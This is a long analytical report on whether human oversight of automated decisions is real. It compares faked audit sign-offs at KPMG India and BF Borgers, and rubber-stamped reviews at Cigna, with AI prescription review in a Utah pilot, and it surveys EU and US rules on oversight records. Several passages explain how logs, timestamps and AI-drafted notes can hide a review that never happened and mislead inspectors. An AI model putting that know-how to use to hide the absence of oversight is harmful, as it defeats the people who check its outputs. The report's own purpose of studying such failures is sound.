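Sending a prescription renewal to the pharmacy is the equivalent of releasing an audit report. In the first phase of Doctronic's pilot in Utah, Dr. Lee has to review the case before the prescription is sent. The pharmacy separately records when the prescription arrives. If it arrived at 10:15 and Dr. Lee's approval is timed at 10:42, the approval came too late to protect the patient. Neither Dr. Lee nor Doctronic can remove the contradiction by changing a clock, because they don't control the pharmacy's record. Audit inspectors rarely have an outside record this simple, although the fax marks in Kabani's files served the same purpose.

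Notes added later are harder to judge. Suppose Doctronic learns that an inspector is coming, and Dr. Lee spends a day adding "checked for interactions" to 200 old approvals. If the system records the true time of each note, the inspector will see that Dr. Lee wrote all 200 that day, weeks after the decisions. As with the McGladrey memo, the timing shows that the notes are late but does not settle whether Dr. Lee checked for interactions at the time. The delay does make the notes nearly worthless as evidence, because few physicians could remember 200 routine renewals.

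An audit team needs some days to assemble thousands of papers, but there is no such reason to leave Dr. Lee's record open. The system could lock the approval and any note when the prescription is sent, and label later entries as additions. This would stop staff from fabricating reviews before an inspection, but it would not stop Dr. Lee from approving a renewal at 10:42 without reading it. Similarly, a deadline cannot stop auditors from signing blank working papers or recording reviews that never happened, as staff did at the audit firm BF Borgers.

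## Review signatures with no review behind them

Auditors sometimes sign for a test or review that never happened. This false sign-off, which many studies call premature sign-off, is the closest thing in auditing to Dr. Lee approving a renewal without reading the patient's answers.

### How common false sign-offs are

Research on the practice began inside the profession. In the 1970s the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants set up the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, whose *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978) lists John Grant Rhode among the research staff. Rhode surveyed 1,526 American auditors. According to Bernardi and Arnold, a majority had signed off a required step without performing it, and later studies found the practice about as common.

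Raghunathan (1991) surveyed 409 people at the eight largest audit firms of the time for *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*. *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002) reports that about 58 percent of them had signed off on audit procedures prematurely at some point in their careers, but that 85 percent did so rarely, very rarely or never. These figures suggest that about 42 percent never did so, 43 percent did so rarely or very rarely, and 15 percent did so more often.

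The most common reasons for signing prematurely were that the auditor thought the step was not essential and that time was short. Senior staff seemed the most likely to do it, usually because they considered the risk low. Arnold and colleagues also cite a survey that asked 112 British auditors why they would consider irregular methods. About 61 percent mentioned budget pressure, 41 percent unimportant work and 30 percent boring work. All three reasons could also apply to a physician who approves 200 routine renewals in a month.

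Auditors may not answer such questions honestly, because a false sign-off can cost them their jobs. Arnold and colleagues summarize a 1991 survey by McNair of 150 staff accountants. In it, 63 percent admitted recording fewer hours than they had worked, which firms did not punish. Only 35 percent admitted to superficial reviews and 21 percent to premature sign-off, both grounds for dismissal. The threat of dismissal may have deterred accountants from doing these things, or only from admitting to them.

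#### Asking without exposing anyone

Randomized response lets researchers ask about misconduct without learning what any one person did. Suppose 120 auditors each roll a die in private. Anyone who rolls 1 to 4 writes down how many times they signed off prematurely in the past year. Anyone who rolls 5 or 6 writes down how many times they ate in a restaurant last month, and the researchers already know that the average for that question is 4. Nobody else knows which question an auditor answered, so an answer of "12" doesn't show that the auditor signed off prematurely.

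About 80 of the auditors should get the question about sign-offs and 40 the one about restaurants. If the 120 answers add up to 960, the restaurant answers should account for 160 of that. The remaining 800 come from 80 auditors, an average of 10 false sign-offs each. However, chance adds noise to the estimate. If 85 auditors happened to roll the question about sign-offs, the total would be 990 and the researchers would estimate 10.4, although the auditors had behaved no differently.

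*A comparative examination of auditor premature sign-offs* (Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing, 1997) compared randomized response with direct questions. Auditors questioned by randomized response reported an average of almost 10 false sign-offs over a year, and those asked directly reported significantly fewer. The higher figure is easier to believe because few people exaggerate their own misconduct, though some auditors may have misunderstood the instructions. A few heavy offenders could also have raised the average, but Arnold and colleagues report that 78 percent of the auditors admitted at least one false sign-off in the previous year.

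Ten false sign-offs a year may still be a small share of an auditor's signatures. If an auditor signs 1,000 papers a year, a figure assumed for illustration, 1 percent of the signatures are false. One of the Kabani files contained 372 signed papers, and at that rate a file of its size would have about four false sign-offs. An inspector could safely trust most individual signatures in such a file but should not assume that all are genuine.

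These surveys mostly concern auditors who sign for their own tests. False signatures on reviews could be more common because they are harder to notice. An auditor who skips a test must invent the results or leave a gap, but a finished paper looks the same whether or not anyone reviewed it.

#### Later surveys

The American figures are decades old, and later surveys don't provide a good replacement. Arnold and colleagues presented a hypothetical case to 200 partners and managers in seven European countries. They found some willingness to sign off prematurely, which varied by country, but a hypothetical case can't show how often people do it. *Underreporting and premature sign‐off in public accounting* found supervisors and managers less likely to sign off prematurely than the seniors and staff below them.

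*The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour* surveyed 145 auditors at the Big Four in Britain and found that auditors knowingly under-report their hours when budgets are tight, either by working in their own time or by recording billable hours as non-billable. This makes time sheets a poor check on false sign-off. An auditor who records two hours for a review that needs six may have skipped most of it or finished it in their own time.

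### When a supervisor finds one

Supervisors are better placed than inspectors to notice false sign-offs, because they know the staff and see the work as it happens. *The organizational response to the discovery of false sign-off* (2011), a survey from Boise State University, asked auditors what they did about false sign-offs they had actually discovered and how their firms responded to the cases they reported. Earlier experiments and interviews had suggested that the practice persists partly because firms do too little to discourage it when someone discovers it.

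In an experiment, Hyatt and Taylor (2013, *The Effects of Time Budget Pressure and Intentionality on Audit Supervisors' Response*) tested how supervisors respond to false sign-offs. Supervisors were more likely to report a false sign-off if the staff member had done it on purpose than if it came from misunderstanding the task. They were less likely to report it if the staff member had been working to a tight time budget.

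That leniency is understandable, but it means supervisors are least likely to report false sign-offs under the conditions that encourage them. A firm's own list of incidents will therefore be too short. The missing cases will tend to come from its most overworked teams, where false sign-offs are most common, so an inspector who relied on the list would underestimate the problem in those teams.

### Blank papers at KPMG India

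In 2017, a KPMG India partner and other members of a team auditing a public company signed off on dozens of blank working papers, according to the PCAOB (2022). They later replaced the blanks with completed papers, in many cases after the firm had issued its audit report. The software let staff change a paper without changing its sign-off date, and KPMG India knew this.

Suppose a reviewer signs a blank paper on February 10, the firm issues its report on March 2, and a colleague fills in the paper on March 20. An inspector who opens the file in August sees a complete paper with a sign-off three weeks before the report. The name and date are genuine, but the reviewer signed before there was anything on the page to review.

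The PCAOB's findings concern when the team did the work, and the PCAOB did not accuse the team of skipping all of it. Some reviewers may have read the finished papers without signing again. Their signatures can't show whether they read them, and any review after the report came too late.

An inspector could catch pages that were changed after they were signed by comparing the time of each signature with the time of the page's last change. Corrected typos would cause many false alarms, so the inspector would also need the earlier versions to see what changed. A better solution is software that cancels a signature whenever somebody changes the page. Reviewers would then have to sign some pages twice, and a tired reviewer might sign the second time without rereading the page.

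Some software makes it easy to sign off on work without reviewing it. At another firm that the PCAOB punished, staff could sign many papers at once without opening them, and some of those papers were blank forms or contained the previous year's work, according to Taxmann's *PCAOB Sanctions Audit Firm for Rule Violations*.

The PCAOB fined KPMG India $1 million and the partner, Sagar Lakhani, $75,000. It also suspended Lakhani for a year. The firm said it had since improved its quality controls, according to Business Standard's *US audit regulator PCAOB imposes penalty of $1 million on KPMG India*.

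### BF Borgers

BF Borgers, an audit firm in Lakewood, Colorado, routinely falsified sign-offs. The SEC (2024) found that staff copied the working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and passed them off as new work. The papers falsely recorded planning meetings, as well as reviews by the firm's owner, Benjamin Borgers, as the partner in charge, and by an engagement quality reviewer.

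In an engagement quality review, a qualified person outside the audit team checks the audit's main judgments. A firm may not issue an audit report without this review, so the reviewer has the same kind of power as Dr. Lee had in the first phase of the Utah pilot.

According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*, Borgers gave one staff member usernames for the staff auditor, the partner and the quality reviewer. That person signed each paper in all three roles within seconds. The file appeared to show that one person had done the work and two others had checked it.

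From January 2021 to June 2023, the firm failed to obtain a quality review for at least 1,625 of its clients' filings, according to Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024). Those filings made up at least 75 percent of the client filings that relied on the firm's work, and included 336 annual and 1,039 quarterly reports by public companies. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent bans from practicing before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

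The firm's clients had little chance of noticing. Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers with Massive Fraud* (2024) points out that the SEC's evidence came from internal meetings and working papers, which clients would not normally see.

#### What the inspectors saw

PCAOB inspectors did see the working papers, and they found serious (Part I.A) deficiencies in 8 of 9 audits in 2019 and 10 of 10 in 2021, according to the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022). In 2022 the count was 11 of 11, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group. Companies kept hiring the firm anyway, and its public-company clients rose from 80 at the 2019 inspection to 168 at the start of the 2021 inspection.

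The 2021 inspectors also came close to finding the missing reviews. In Part I.B of their report, they wrote that none of the ten files contained enough information for an experienced auditor to understand what the quality reviewer had done. The files lacked evidence that the reviewer had considered how the team responded to the most significant risks.

According to Part II, it was impossible to tell who had reviewed the papers because all the quality reviewers signed through a single account with the initials "DA". Several other people could also use the account, including the partners whose audits the reviewers were supposed to check. A partner could therefore have approved their own work as "DA", and the file would not have shown it.

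The workload was another warning sign. One partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year, which leaves 1.7 working days for each if the partner works 250 days and does nothing else. One quality reviewer had 103 audits and another had 74. The inspectors also doubted that either of the two people who reviewed almost all the firm's audits knew enough to review them.

But the inspectors criticized the reviewers for missing deficiencies in all ten audits, rather than concluding that no reviews had taken place. The reviewers may in fact have looked at these ten audits and missed the deficiencies. Most of the audits covered financial years ending in 2020, near the start of the period that the SEC examined, and the SEC's figure of "at least 75 percent" allows for some real reviews.

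The inspectors correctly treated the shared account as a problem of documentation and quality control, but the firm could have fixed that problem by giving each reviewer a separate username, without doing any reviews. One person with several usernames could still have signed for everybody, as the SEC later found.

Two further checks might have exposed the fraud. Comparing this year's papers with last year's would have shown that only the dates had changed. Honest auditors reuse templates, but their results should differ from year to year. The software's log could also have shown three people signing within seconds of each other. An inspector who looked only at the dates would have missed this, because it is normal for a reviewer to sign on the same day as the person who did the work.

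Investors learned about the shared account much later than the inspectors did, because a 12-month confidentiality period for Part II kept the PCAOB from publishing that part of its December 2022 report until December 2023. That month, Canada's audit regulator barred the firm from taking new Canadian clients after finding 19 violations of professional standards, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group. In May 2024, the SEC barred the firm from auditing American public companies.

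### Watching the work as well as reading the record

Measuring the share of false signatures requires someone to watch the work and compare it with the record. Researchers have done this with surgical safety checklists, which the operating team is supposed to pause and go through together before the first incision. The checks include the patient's name and the planned procedure.

Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, observed 142 operations on children. The hospital's own data showed that teams had completed the pre-incision checklist every time, but the observers did not see any team complete the whole list. On average, teams carried out 4 of its 13 checks.

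The observers may have missed some checks that people made quietly or before the pause. But people tend to be more careful when watched, so the teams may have done even less on other days. One hospital's results also can't establish a rate for hospitals in general, let alone for auditors. Still, the gap is large enough to show that records can report 100 percent completion when the work is very incomplete.

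Most of what the observers saw was perfunctory rather than fabricated. The teams did some of the checks, then recorded the whole list as complete. A reader of the hospital's data could not have told which checks the teams had skipped.

Observation works well for a checklist because people say the items aloud. It would work less well for Dr. Lee, who reviews a case by reading silently. An observer could confirm that Dr. Lee opened the patient's answers, but not that Dr. Lee thought about them.

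### Which kinds a file reader can catch

| Kind | Traces that could reveal it | Chance that a file reader catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent review | No signature where the rules require one | High |
| Fabricated review | Several people's signatures within seconds, a shared account, a signature older than the page's contents, text copied from last year | Good if the people were careless and the inspector checks the logs, otherwise low |
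| Perfunctory review | An obvious error on a page that the reviewer approved | Low, because a careful reviewer can also miss an error |
| Powerless review | Too many cases for one person, or a reviewer without access to the evidence | Low from one file, better from staffing and access records |

People who fabricate a review can easily avoid leaving these traces. The staff member at BF Borgers could have waited an hour between signatures. According to the PCAOB, staff at KPMG Colombia used administrative passwords to backdate changes to working papers. Even a log is therefore reliable only if the people under inspection can't alter it.

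Errors that the reviewer approved are harder to hide, because the reviewer would have to find them first. One missed error proves little, but in all ten BF Borgers audits the quality reviewer had missed a deficiency in an area that the audit team had marked as a significant risk. That pattern is strong evidence that the reviews were not working, whether the reviewers had signed without looking, lacked the time or lacked the knowledge. The inspectors could see it because they judged the underlying audit work themselves instead of relying on the signatures.

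Dr. Lee's approval gives an inspector less to examine, because it includes no working paper that could be blank or copied. The inspector would have to review the renewal again to find errors that Dr. Lee should have caught.

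## What records AI oversight leaves and what the law requires

An inspector can repeat Dr. Lee's reviews only if somebody kept the patients' answers, the AI's recommendations and Dr. Lee's decisions. The law largely determines what organizations keep. It can require a person to oversee an AI system, require a record of that oversight, or require evidence that the oversight catches errors. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires early physician review and monthly figures on how often the physicians and the AI agree, but no evidence that the physicians would notice a bad renewal. The main European and American laws mostly don't require such evidence either.

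### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed rules on human oversight. These rules cover high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If Doctronic sold its system to a clinic in Lyon, Doctronic would be the provider and the clinic would be the deployer.

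Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (text reproduced in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*).

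Most of these duties make oversight possible but don't ensure that it happens. A system might satisfy them with a clear interface, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, even if Dr. Lee approves every case without reading it.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

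The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If Dr. Lee has no way to hold a renewal, the clinic has arguably broken this rule, however many approvals it has on file.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to offer an organization chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, the decisions they may make, the events that should trigger an intervention, how to escalate a problem, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An inspector could check most of these records without judging how closely anyone read a case.

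Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI report, a developer might watch for falling accuracy across thousands, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the system. A completed template would help an inspector see who was supposed to be able to intervene. But it describes how oversight was designed, so it can't show whether anyone followed the design on a particular day.

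#### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the article expressly requires the log to identify the people who verified the results. A prescription system's log might therefore comply with Article 12 if it recorded what the AI recommended but not which physician approved it.

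Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Future of Life Institute). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, for logs "under their control". Other laws may require longer retention, as they often do for medical records.

The six-month minimum for keeping AI logs is short for records that inspectors need to read. The PCAOB's AS 1215 requires American auditors to keep their files for seven years, and inspectors usually read them months after the audit. If a company deleted its AI logs after six months, an inspector who arrived in August would find no logs of an approval from January.

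#### When the rules apply

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow setup of national authorities. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A European version of Doctronic's system would probably count as a medical device and fall under the later date.

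The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff. Organizations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

### Decisions made solely by a machine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes or the person has explicitly agreed to. When an organization relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene.

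The article does not cover decisions in which a human took a real part, which gives organizations a reason to put a person's name on a decision. For example, if a bank employee signs every loan refusal that an AI recommends, the bank would like to say that the employee decided.

European data protection authorities stated in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that human involvement must be meaningful and more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the AI's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated. Under the guidelines, organizations should also record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, when they assess a system's risks to people's data. Courts have since had to decide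 whether particular reviews were more than symbolic.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, goes further in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It argues that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is making the decisions and set up effective oversight of it. The EDPS presents this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. An inspector applying it would have to work out what counts as heavy reliance, which agreement rates alone can't show.

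The GDPR comes closer than the AI Act to testing whether oversight is real, because a decision's legal status depends on how much the reviewer actually influences it. But it sets no standard for catching errors. A reviewer who changes some decisions has influence but may still miss most of the bad ones.

### American rules for frontier developers

American laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, regulate how these companies manage risk but do not require a person to review individual outputs.

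California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It also forbids materially false statements about whether a company follows its own framework. If a company promised in its framework that a person would approve certain risky AI actions, and staff fabricated the approvals, the company could be in breach even though SB 53 never required those approvals.

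New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report any incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and in 2028 it will become the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These audits could produce evidence about whether oversight works, but only if the auditors test it. An auditor who only confirmed that a company had written procedures would learn little about whether anyone follows them.

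The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will presumably use.

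| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Human oversight | Record of oversight | Evidence that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers must make it possible | Not required | No test specified |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Same dates | Not required | Logs of system events, with reviewers' identities only for remote biometric identification | Not required |
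| AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | Deployers must assign competent people with authority | Deployers must keep the logs they control | Not required |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Needed to keep a decision outside the rule, or when a person is entitled to ask for it | Expected under regulators' guidelines | Reviewer must have real influence, but nobody has to measure errors caught |
| California SB 53 | In force | No review of individual outputs | Published safety framework | Not required |
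| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No review of individual outputs | Published safety framework | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | No review of individual outputs | Annual independent audit | Depends on what the auditors test |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, first deadline December 31, 2026 | Internal safety teams | Standards for internal controls due January 31, 2027 | Depends on what the auditors test |

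### An AI review log compared with an audit file

An inspector who gets hold of an AI review log has some advantages over someone reading an audit file, and some new problems.

| | Audit file | AI review log | Effect on the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times | Staff at several firms backdated them | The system can record each step automatically | Helps, if the people under inspection can't change the clock |
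| Number of cases | Few per partner, with a thick file for each | Thousands per reviewer, with a few lines for each | Reveals patterns but says little about one case |
| Underlying material | The client's books stay out of reach | The system can store the input with the decision | Helps |
| Recorded reasons | Memos by the audit team | Often only a click, or a note that an AI may have drafted | Hurts |
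| Control of the record | The audit firm | The provider, the deployer or both | Mixed |
| Later changes | Additions after 14 days need a date, a name and a reason | Visible only if the system keeps earlier versions | Depends on the software |
| Minimum retention | Seven years | Six months under the AI Act | Hurts |

Automatically recorded times can show how long a review took, which an audit file doesn't have to include. If the log shows that Dr. Lee opened and approved 200 renewals in 20 minutes, each one took six seconds on average, which is too short to read a patient's answers. A long recorded time proves much less, because Dr. Lee may have left the case open while doing something else.

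The large number of cases lets an inspector compare reviewers. Suppose the system randomly assigns 1,000 renewals each to Dr. Lee and a colleague, and Dr. Lee rejects 2 while the colleague rejects 12. If both were equally likely to reject a renewal, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3 percent of the time. The inspector would have good reason to look more closely at both physicians, since Dr. Lee may be careless or the colleague may be too cautious. An audit partner signs too few audits in a year for such a comparison.

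It matters who controls the log, because they may want it to look good. If Doctronic runs the log, Dr. Lee can't rewrite it, but Doctronic has an interest in showing that physicians check its system. The clinic might not hold a log, since Article 26 covers only logs under the deployer's control. The inspector would then have to get the log from the provider.

Article 12 does not expressly require logs to show whether they were later changed. A European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on protecting logs but is still a draft. Without such protection, an AI log could be easier to alter than an audit file, because one database command can change thousands of entries.

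Even an unaltered log may leave out what the reviewer saw. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission website, Phiri (2026) gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI's recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what was on the clinician's screen, what confidence the AI reported, which model version was running, and whether the clinician could still have stopped the action. Phiri believes far more organizations can show that an override happened than can reconstruct these details. This is Phiri's impression, not a survey finding, and Phiri has since developed a framework for keeping such records.

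Royce Priem replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of the decision. If nobody captures what was on the screen, later paperwork can't recover it. This is less of a problem for auditors because the paper a reviewer signed normally stays in the file. For AI review, the system would have to save the screen's contents, or enough data to rebuild them, with each approval.

### Reasons that a machine can write

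Inspectors have traditionally learned a lot from written reasons. A note such as "Patient reports mild dizziness, blood pressure 128/80, no interacting medicines, renew" used to be decent evidence that the physician had read the case, because it was hard to write without doing so. A language model can now produce that note from the patient's answers in a second, and the physician can sign it without reading the answers or the note.

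A hypothetical example shows how much evidence is lost when an AI drafts the notes. Suppose physicians approve 1,000 renewals but read only 700 of them. Without an AI, they write a specific note for 80 percent of the cases they read and fake one for 10 percent of those they skipped. With an AI, every case gets a specific note.

| | Specific notes on cases read | Specific notes on cases skipped | Chance that a case with a specific note was read |
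|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians write the notes | 560 | 30 | 95% |
| AI drafts the notes | 700 | 300 | 70% |

In the second row, the inspector learns nothing from the note, because physicians read 70 percent of all the cases anyway. The inspector also can no longer treat a missing note as a warning. When physicians wrote their own notes, they had read only about a third of the cases that lacked a specific note.

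Auditors could fake working papers before language models existed, but their shortcuts left traces, such as the copied text in BF Borgers's files. A language model can write a different, accurate note for every patient, so a search for copied text would find nothing.

An error in a machine-written note can still expose a careless reviewer. Suppose the patient lists a potassium supplement, but the AI writes "no other medicines" in its draft. If Dr. Lee signs the draft unchanged, an inspector who compares it with the patient's answers has evidence that Dr. Lee did not check it. However, such errors become rarer as models improve.

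The log could also mark which words the AI wrote and keep the AI's original draft, so the inspector would know whether Dr. Lee had added anything. But Dr. Lee could make a trivial edit, or paste in text from another AI tool, which the log would record as Dr. Lee's own.

Mototsugu Shiraki, another participant in the discussion that Phiri started, suggests recording, at the time of each decision, the clinician's aim, the limits of their authority and the reasons for their judgment. This would prevent people from inventing reasons months later, but a model could still fill in all the fields on the spot, so a more detailed form may just produce more machine-written text.

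AI systems are also starting to read compliance documents. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, describe AI agents that look for breaches of the AI Act in companies' own answers to questionnaires. They tested the agents on 41 answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. The agents scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed gaps and false alarms, while the best alternative scored 0.53.

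That result is useful for sorting paperwork, but the experts and the agents both judged only written answers. The agents look for five kinds of gap in human oversight, including missing override functions and poorly informed overseers, but none of the five covers a reviewer who fails to notice errors. They clear a company of a gap when its answer contains certain reassuring phrases, unless other wording, such as "partially", casts doubt on them. If a company used a language model to write its answers, the agents would be assessing machine-written text, and nobody would have looked at Dr. Lee's work.

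### Checklists or tests of performance

If good documents no longer show that anyone was thinking, regulators need another way to decide whether oversight complies with the law. Langer and colleagues describe a range of options between checklists and empirical tests.

An auditor using a checklist based on Article 14 checks whether the overseers have been told about their tendency to trust the AI too much, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. These checks are quick and the same for every company, but a clinic could pass them all while its physicians approve everything without reading it.

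In an empirical test, overseers monitor the AI for a set period while researchers measure whether they notice its errors and correctly override them. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining the AI's recommendations, to see which helps people catch more errors. These tests give direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not carry over between settings. For example, watching a self-driving car requires hours of attention, while reviewing job applications may require training in ethics. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test when the AI is updated or the staff change.

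Some of the Act's aims are hard to test. It is meant to protect fundamental rights, including fairness, but fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. An experimenter can plant a wrong dose in a prescription and count who notices, but there may be no agreed answer to whether a reviewer should have rejected a ranking of job applicants as unfair.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. Under that rule, a clinic with only nominal oversight could avoid testing by having a full set of training certificates and perfect logs. It would be safer to test some organizations at random and others because their errors would do the most harm, much as the PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect.

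They also warn that, without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. One remedy is to make the company commit to a target beforehand. If the clinic had stated that its physicians should catch at least nine in ten dangerous renewals, it couldn't later present catching six in ten as a success.

#### What the standards bodies have chosen

The choice between checklists and tests will depend heavily on technical standards. Once the EU adopts a standard for the AI Act, authorities presume that any system meeting it complies with the parts of the law it covers, so most providers will probably meet the standard and do little more.

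In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on providers' quality management.

The draft on human oversight, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), combines the two approaches, with one clause on making overseers aware of automation bias and another on testing for it. Other clauses cover overloaded reviewers, reviews after the event, functions for overriding the AI, and documentation. For remote biometric identification, the draft also covers technical barriers against using unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent.

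Including a test for automation bias is a real improvement on a checklist, but how much it reveals will depend on who takes it and where. If a provider tests volunteers before selling the system, the result may show that attentive people can spot the system's errors on that screen, but not whether Dr. Lee spots them on a Friday afternoon with 150 cases waiting. DIN notes that the public comment period ended on October 7, 2026. The text may still change.

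The draft standards on record-keeping require less concerning human reviewers. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline*, non-binding advice from Spain's AI agency, refers to an earlier draft that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The standards bodies have since separated logging from oversight. CEN-CENELEC's logging draft includes the clause on people involved in review only in its extra rules for remote biometric identification, as Article 12 does.

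An international standard on logging is further along. It had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) describes the standard as making logs useful for monitoring and auditing. If the European logging draft keeps its present structure, a provider could follow it and still leave Dr. Lee's name out of the log, unless the provider's own risk analysis or another law required the name.

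## Known cases of nominal AI oversight and how they came to light

Two health insurers, a ride-hailing company and a government have faced evidence that the people who were supposed to check their automated decisions did little to change them. Each could point to a named reviewer or a review procedure, so an inspector who only confirmed that a human was involved would probably have passed all four.

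### Cigna's batch denials

In early 2022 the American health insurer Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. The denial letter said the test was not "medically necessary" and was signed by a Cigna medical director, one of the doctors the company employs to review claims. Many states require such a review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

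In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that one doctor at the health insurer Cigna had denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A Cigna system called PxDx checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those Cigna accepted for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the system marked the claim for denial, and medical directors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

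Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reading each of the 121,000 claims for just five minutes would have occupied about 30 doctors full time.

The doctors' signatures were genuine, but former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records, which makes these reviews fabricated rather than perfunctory. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

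Cigna called this description incorrect. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews happen after treatment and therefore don't deny anyone care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether or not it is one, a fixed list raises the same problem as an AI model if a doctor signs its output without reading it.

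An inspector who read van Terheyden's file would have found a decision, a reason and a doctor's signature. Reporters exposed the system using a spreadsheet that Cigna sent its medical directors every month, which showed how many PxDx cases each had handled. They saw a copy and interviewed former staff. An inspector with the right to request the same spreadsheet could have found the problem without opening any patient files.

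Appeals would have been a poor warning, since Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Patients have since brought class actions in California and Connecticut. Courthouse News reports that the California judge dismissed three of the plaintiffs because Cigna said PxDx had not evaluated their claims. It seems that even patients who sued could not tell from a denial letter how Cigna had decided their claims.

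By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the California case, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent other patients by October 29. The court's existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing-home care for many older Americans. Its nH Predict system estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and that medical directors make every decision to stop paying, based on the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people.

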